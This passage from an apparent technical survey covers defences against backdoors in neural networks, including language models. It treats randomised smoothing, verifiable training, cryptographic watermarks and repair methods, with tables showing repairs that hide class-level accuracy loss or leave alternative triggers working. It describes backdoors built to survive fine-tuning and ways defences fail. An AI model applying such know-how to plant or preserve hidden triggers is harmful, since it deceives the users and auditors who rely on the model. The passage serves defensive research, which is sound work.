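Their method grew out of older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds two numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Instead of asking it for $x+y$ directly, the user picks a random number $u$ and has the program calculate

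$$(x+u)+(y-u)$$

This takes three calls to the program, and if their errors are independent, all three are correct about 61% of the time. Repeating the calculation with 101 different values of $u$ and taking the most common answer reduces the chance of an error to about 1% or less. An attacker who corrupts the program's answer for one pair $(x,y)$ gains almost nothing, because the program hardly ever receives that pair.

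The same idea works for a model if the correct answers to its task have a suitable structure. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. Because these conditions concern the task, the attacker can't break them by tampering with the model. The defender needs only query access. Nobody has shown that recognising photographs or writing text has this structure, so the theorems don't yet guarantee protection for the models most people use.

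A simpler approach, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's outputs. The 2022 paper proves that this can neutralise a backdoor if the trigger is much smaller than the noise and the correct answers vary smoothly. More noise protects against larger triggers but lowers accuracy. Smoothing also fails if the attacker corrupts the model's answers to every input near a chosen one, which the attacker can do without noticeably lowering overall accuracy. The 2024 method avoids this problem by sending the model random inputs that look like normal data.

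Fine-tuning is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022) shows how to rewrite any network as a modestly larger one whose weights don't change when it is fine-tuned by gradient descent. The rewritten network gives the same answers as the original, including to triggered inputs. A user would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect, but the backdoor would remain.

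### Controlling how the model is made

A customer who trains the model on trusted data with trusted code doesn't have to detect tampering by a supplier. If the customer lacks the computing power to train the model, the supplier could provide a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data.

Such a proof must also cover the random numbers, since the 2022 white-box attacks change only those. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply them, that the supplier prove it drew them fairly, or that several servers generate them together so that one honest server is enough. All of this would cost the supplier considerably more than ordinary training. It also works only if the customer can specify the training program in advance, and many customers pay a supplier for its expertise in choosing one.

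### Cryptography for the model's owner

A model's owner can use a signature-based backdoor as a watermark. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) add a separate signature checker to an image classifier. When an image carries a valid signature, the checker changes the classifier's answer in a prearranged way, which lets an auditor verify who owns the model. Adding the checker doesn't change the classifier's parameters, so clean accuracy stays the same, and fine-tuning the classifier doesn't weaken the watermark.

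The same checker can restrict a model to authorised users by making it give wrong answers to anyone without a valid signature. It can also help trace a leak if the owner gives each user a different signature and keeps a matching set of test images for each. A leaked copy performs well on a user's test images only with that user's signature.

Ngo and colleagues prove their guarantees only against people who have just query access. A thief with the whole model could presumably find and delete the checker. The watermark also doesn't stop someone from training a new model on the old one's answers, because the new model wouldn't include the checker.

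Bogdanov and colleagues' secret vector $z$ can serve as a watermark built into the network. To prove who trained a model, the trainer reveals $z$, and anyone can check with two queries that the model gives nearly the same output for $z$ as for an all-zero input. Nobody else can efficiently find a vector that passes this check. But once the trainer reveals $z$, others can copy it, a problem Adi and colleagues also faced with their secret images. A zero-knowledge proof would convince an auditor without revealing $z$, and Bogdanov and colleagues expect it to be practical because the check is so simple. A thief might still invalidate the proof by retraining the first layer, since the design requires that layer to stay fixed.

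## Removing a backdoor and what that does to clean accuracy

Someone who finds a backdoor in a model can train a new model on clean data. Many users lack the original data or the computing power, so they may try to repair the existing model instead, usually with a small set of clean examples and no knowledge of the trigger. A good repair stops the trigger from working and changes nothing else. This is hard because the model's predictions on ordinary inputs often depend on the same parameters as the backdoor.

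### Fine-tuning on clean data

The simplest repair is to train the model further on clean examples, but this often leaves the backdoor in place. In the two-feature classifier, for example, clean examples contain no information about $c$, the weight that makes the trigger work, so training on them does not change $c$.

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, write down what a defender would ideally minimise:

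$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]}_{\text{clean loss}}\;-\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(T(x)),y_t)\big]}_{\text{backdoor loss}}$$

The backdoor loss is low when the trigger works, so the defender wants it to be high. Fine-tuning on clean examples optimizes only the first term, because the defender doesn't know the trigger $T$ or the target label $y_t$.

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned networks with four kinds of backdoor, then measured clean loss and backdoor loss along the straight line from the original parameters to the fine-tuned ones. Clean loss fell along this line, but backdoor loss stayed low for every attack except BadNets. A shortage of examples can't explain this result, because the researchers used all the clean data they had. When they continued along the same line past the fine-tuned parameters, the attacks became much less successful and clean loss hardly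 changed.

Fine-tuning can also lower clean accuracy. A network fine-tuned on only a few examples per class can overfit them and become worse at recognising other inputs.

### Moving away from the starting point

These results suggested a second kind of repair, which Wei and colleagues call D3. It looks for parameters as far as possible from the backdoored ones that still do well on the clean examples:

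$$\max_\theta \; d(\theta,\theta_{\text{init}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\le\epsilon$$

To argue that distance helps, they assume that the attacker's training ended at a minimum of the backdoor loss, near which the loss rises with the square of the distance moved. If fine-tuning raises the backdoor loss by 0.05, moving twice as far in the same direction should raise it by about 0.2. But a minimum can be flat in some directions, and moving along one of those wouldn't weaken the backdoor at all. In the two-feature example, changing only the weight on $x_1$ leaves $c$ unchanged.

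Moving the parameters far from their original values also risks harming normal behaviour, because those values contain what the network learned from the full training set, and the defender has only a small sample to relearn it from. Wei and colleagues therefore measure distance only in one or a few layers, such as the last. They also keep the overall size of those weights constant, since doubling them all would add distance without changing which label scores highest.

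### Pruning neurons

Pruning switches off neurons that seem to be involved in the backdoor. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) removes neurons that respond weakly to clean inputs and then fine-tunes what remains. This completely disabled the backdoor in most of its tests on attacks with a chosen target label. However, the success rate of an attack that made a traffic-sign network give any wrong answer fell only from 99% to 29%.

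*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) introduced a later method that prunes the most sensitive neurons instead of relying on weak responses. It finds them by disturbing the neurons in the way that does the most harm. Backdoored networks break down more easily than clean ones when disturbed this way, and they tend to give the target label even for clean inputs.

Both methods work best when the backdoor uses its own neurons. A neuron that pushes the network towards "airplane" when the trigger is present may also do so for real airplanes, in which case pruning it weakens both responses. A neuron that rarely responds to clean inputs may still help the network recognize an uncommon class.

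### Unlearning a trigger

If trigger inversion has recovered a likely trigger, the defender can add it to clean images and train the network on them with their correct labels. This targets the backdoor directly, but it needs a usable pattern. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) found one compact enough to unlearn in about 71% of its test settings and used clean fine-tuning in the rest. When the attacker's chosen label is uncertain, it treats several candidate labels, and each additional one may reduce clean accuracy. Other methods repeatedly search for changes to the input that fool the network and train it to resist them, without trying to recover the real trigger.

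According to *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), unlearning can come close to removing a backdoor completely only if the task used for unlearning matches the backdoor task and doesn't overlap with the normal task. Avoiding this overlap is hard because the backdoor leads to the same label as the target class.

Hsieh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks using Activation-Guided Model Editing*, show how badly this can go. They ran images with the trigger through a network, recorded the activations in its later layers and used them to rescale the weights there, so as to weaken whatever the trigger had activated. The network then tended to forget the whole target class. They added a second step, a brief round of fine-tuning, to bring the class back. These are their averages over three runs in which the defender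 knew the trigger, in per cent:

| Dataset | Stage | Attack success | Overall clean accuracy | Accuracy on the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Before | 94.5 | 70.5 | – |
| | After editing | 0.0 | 65.5 | 0.0 |
| | After fine-tuning | 9.8 | 59.9 | 42.1 |
| CINIC-10 | Before | 96.3 | 57.4 | – |
| | After editing | 0.0 | 53.1 | 0.0 |
| | After fine-tuning | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet (top five) | Before | 95.3 | 45.2 | – |
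| | After editing | 0.5 | 34.2 | 1.6 |
| | After fine-tuning | 0.9 | 44.3 | 4.1 |

For Tiny ImageNet, an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the network's five most probable. On CIFAR-10, editing lowered overall accuracy by five points, which a user might accept, but the network no longer recognised any images of the target class. Fine-tuning restored some of the accuracy on that class but lowered the average accuracy of the other nine from 72.8% to 61.8%. On CINIC-10, another dataset with ten labels, the second step reduced accuracy to chance level.

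Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so losing one completely lowers overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point. The result on this dataset would look like a success in most papers because the attack almost never worked and overall accuracy was within a point of where it started, but that average could hide the loss of a whole class.

### Measuring the damage class by class

Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, tested how often a good average hides damage of this kind. They compare each class's accuracy $A_c$ before and after the repair and count only losses:

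$$D_c=\max\big(A_c^{\text{before}}-A_c^{\text{after}},\,0\big)$$

The worst-class loss is the largest $D_c$ over all classes. If accuracy falls from 80% to 50% on one class, rises from 50% to 80% on another and stays the same on the rest, the worst-class loss is 30 points. If the classes are the same size, overall accuracy doesn't change.

Song and colleagues used three datasets: CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and German traffic signs (43 classes). For each dataset, they trained one network with a BadNets backdoor, one with WaNet and one with the input-aware attack. They then applied six repairs: fine-tuning, fine-pruning, adversarial neuron pruning, D3, an adversarial unlearning method called I-BAU, and attention distillation. Attention distillation fine-tunes a copy of the network, then trains the backdoored network to imitate where the copy's inner layers respond most strongly.

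Song and colleagues ran every repair three times, each time with a different random 5% of the training set as clean data. For CIFAR-100, that is 2,500 images, or about 25 per class. Each run produced several candidate networks, for example after different numbers of passes through the data or with different pruning thresholds. They discarded any candidate with an attack success rate above 10% and kept the one with the best overall clean accuracy. They looked at individual classes only after making this choice, so they couldn't have picked networks that made the problem look worse.

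This selection favors the repairs because it requires the attack success rate, which a real defender can't measure without the trigger. Fine-tuning and attention distillation did not reduce the input-aware attack's success rate to 10% on any of the three datasets, and a defender who used them would have had no obvious sign of failure. Excluding those six cases leaves 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair.

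In the CIFAR-100 results below, the first figure in each cell is the change in overall clean accuracy and the second is the worst-class loss, both in percentage points.

| Repair | BadNets | WaNet | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.58 / 13.7 | +1.98 / 9.0 | Attack survived |
| Fine-pruning | −0.55 / 16.0 | −1.14 / 15.7 | +5.17 / 9.7 |
| Attention distillation | −8.98 / 30.3 | −3.14 / 19.0 | Attack survived |
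| Adversarial neuron pruning | −1.91 / 52.0 | +2.20 / 16.7 | +0.22 / 11.3 |
| I-BAU | −4.60 / 29.0 | −1.46 / 24.5 | −0.69 / 29.5 |
| D3 | −7.72 / 29.7 | −7.07 / 25.7 | +0.72 / 25.0 |

D3 reduced the input-aware attack's success rate to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, a complete success by the usual measures. But accuracy in the worst-hit class fell by 24 to 26 points in every run. Against BadNets, adversarial neuron pruning lowered overall accuracy by 1.91 points and accuracy in one class by 52 points.

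### How the average hides it

The change in overall accuracy is the average of the changes in each class, weighted by the share $w_c$ of test images that belong to it:

$$\Delta A=\sum_c w_c\,\big(A_c^{\text{after}}-A_c^{\text{before}}\big)$$

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of equal size, so a 52-point loss in one of them lowers overall accuracy by

$$\frac{52}{100}=0.52$$

percentage points. The other 99 classes must account for the remaining 1.39 points of the loss, about 1.4 points each. In a dataset with ten classes, the same damage would cost 5.2 points and be much harder to miss.

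Removing a backdoor can raise overall accuracy while sharply lowering it for some classes. With D3 and the input-aware attack, the 20 worst-hit classes lost an average of 11.1 points, enough to lower overall accuracy by 2.2 points by itself. Overall accuracy instead rose by 0.72 points, so the other 80 classes must have gained about 3.7 points on average.

Some of these gains probably have little to do with the backdoor. The input-aware network started at 63.6%, while the other two started at 66.4% and 69.7%, so it had more to gain from further training. Extra training also seemed to explain much of WaNet's recovery in the BackdoorBench experiments.

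Part of the worst-class loss is noise. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, and the worst of 100 classes will show a large loss even if the repair has no systematic effect. Suppose a repair changes whether the network is right on 20 images in each class, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Each class's change then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5 points, and the largest loss among 100 classes would typically be about 11 points. Many of the losses between 9 and 16 points could therefore be mostly chance, but the losses of 25 and 52 points could not be. Running the same repairs on networks without backdoors would give a better baseline, but Song and colleagues don't report such a test.

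The pattern on CIFAR-100 also appeared on traffic signs, where overall accuracy rose in 14 of the 16 combinations. In one of these, I-BAU removed the input-aware backdoor and raised overall accuracy by 0.69 points, but accuracy on one sign fell by 25 points.

Results were similar for other attack targets and architectures, although the size of the damage varied widely. When removing BadNets, D3 lowered overall accuracy by 7.7 points on a ResNet-18 but raised it by 0.9 points on a VGG-19. Some repairs did little harm to any class. In a separate CIFAR-10 test of two clean-label attacks and two other repair methods, the worst-class accuracy loss was below three points in three of the four combinations and 13.8 points in the fourth.

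### Which classes suffer

Song and colleagues found that checking only the target class isn't enough, though Hsieh and colleagues' results might suggest it is. In 36 of the 48 combinations, the target class was not the worst hit in any run. After the repairs of the WaNet traffic-sign network, for example, the target class lost nothing, while some other sign lost between 5 and 16 points.

The target class is still at more risk than a class picked at random. In 36 of the 48 combinations, the target was not the worst-hit class in any of the three runs. If every class were equally likely to be hit worst, this would be true of about 42. Most of the difference comes from adversarial neuron pruning, the only repair under which the target was the worst-hit class in all three runs. This happened in five combinations, including the one with the 52-point loss. The result fits the idea that the neurons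 that carry a backdoor also help the network to recognise the real target class.

The repairs also mostly hurt different classes. Song and colleagues listed the worst-hit fifth of the classes for each repair and compared the lists in pairs, dividing the number of classes on both lists by the number on at least one. The median was 0.22. Two random lists would score a little over 0.1, so the repairs agree somewhat, but a defender can't predict the damage from one repair by looking at another. The practical remedy is to measure accuracy on every class before and after the repair, which requires enough labelled test images of each class to tell a real loss from noise.

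### Whether a low attack success rate means removal

Researchers usually judge a repair by whether the original trigger still works. But a trigger can stop working while the network keeps much of what it learned from the poisoned data. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) warns that a very low attack success rate doesn't show that a repair has eliminated the backdoor's features, and that an attacker may be able to reactivate the backdoor from what is left. This matters most when other people adapt the repaired model to their own tasks.

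In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative triggers, which are patterns that differ from the original trigger but lead to the same target label. According to their introduction, these alternatives still worked more than 90% of the time after repairs had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance. But in their tables for two repair methods on CIFAR-10, the alternatives worked only 63% to 87% of the time after repair, and the original triggers worked 8% to 21% of the time.

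It is less clear that the alternative triggers use the planted backdoor, because networks without any backdoor are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. Abad and colleagues made each alternative trigger for one particular image, as is done for adversarial examples, whereas the BadNets square works on almost any image. They found that the original triggers did no better than chance on unaltered networks, but they do not report testing the alternative triggers on such networks.

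They argue that the alternatives belong to the backdoor because they affect the network's internal activations in much the same way as the original trigger. This is weak evidence, because any input that the network confidently classifies as the target label is likely to have activations that favour that label, whether or not the network has a backdoor.

A repaired network may still be easy to trick into predicting the attacker's label, and a test with the original trigger won't reveal this. To find out how much of this weakness the attacker planted, one would have to compare the repaired network with a clean one of similar accuracy.

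### Repair in the TrojAI programme

TrojAI added backdoor removal to its goals in 2022. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor completely without damaging a model's normal performance. The methods they tested can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that the model is clean afterwards.

The programme scored each method by a measure called fidelity:

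$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair cuts attack success from 95% to 19% and clean accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. For models that never had a backdoor, the first factor is set at 1. The measure uses overall accuracy and the original trigger, so it would miss both a ruined class and an alternative trigger.

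Reese and colleagues give these results for image classifiers:

| Method | Attack success after (%) | Clean accuracy, backdoored models (%) | Clean accuracy, clean models (%) | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24 | 71 | 51 | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20 | 84 | 91 | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7 | 96 | 98 | 0.97 |

The report's text gives 0.94 for the last method instead of 0.97. Only the first method repairs the model. The other two leave its parameters unchanged and add a second network that examines every input, using 300 clean reference images. The programme's researchers trained that network on 288 classifiers, half with known backdoors. Few users could obtain such a set.

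Pruning harmed clean models more than backdoored ones, reducing the clean models' accuracy to 51%. A user who pruned a model because of a false alarm would have lost far more accuracy than most backdoors remove. Pruning's fidelity was 0.52, but a program that returned every model unchanged would score 0.5 if half the models were clean, because it would score 1 on each clean model and 0 on each backdoored one.

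The report describes two other repairs as promising. Selective amnesia trains the model on clean examples with random labels until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small, correctly labelled set. The other repair replaces the last layer with fixed, symmetrical weights and fine-tunes the remaining layers. The chapter on mitigation gives no accuracy figures for either.

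Language models proved harder to repair. The programme measured their performance by their score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, instead of clean accuracy. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best fidelity was 0.52, and the trigger still worked 66% of the time. The published averages imply that about four in seven of the models had backdoors, so leaving every model unchanged would have scored about 0.43. Another entry reduced attack success to 40%, the lowest on the leaderboard, but its models scored 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four answers.
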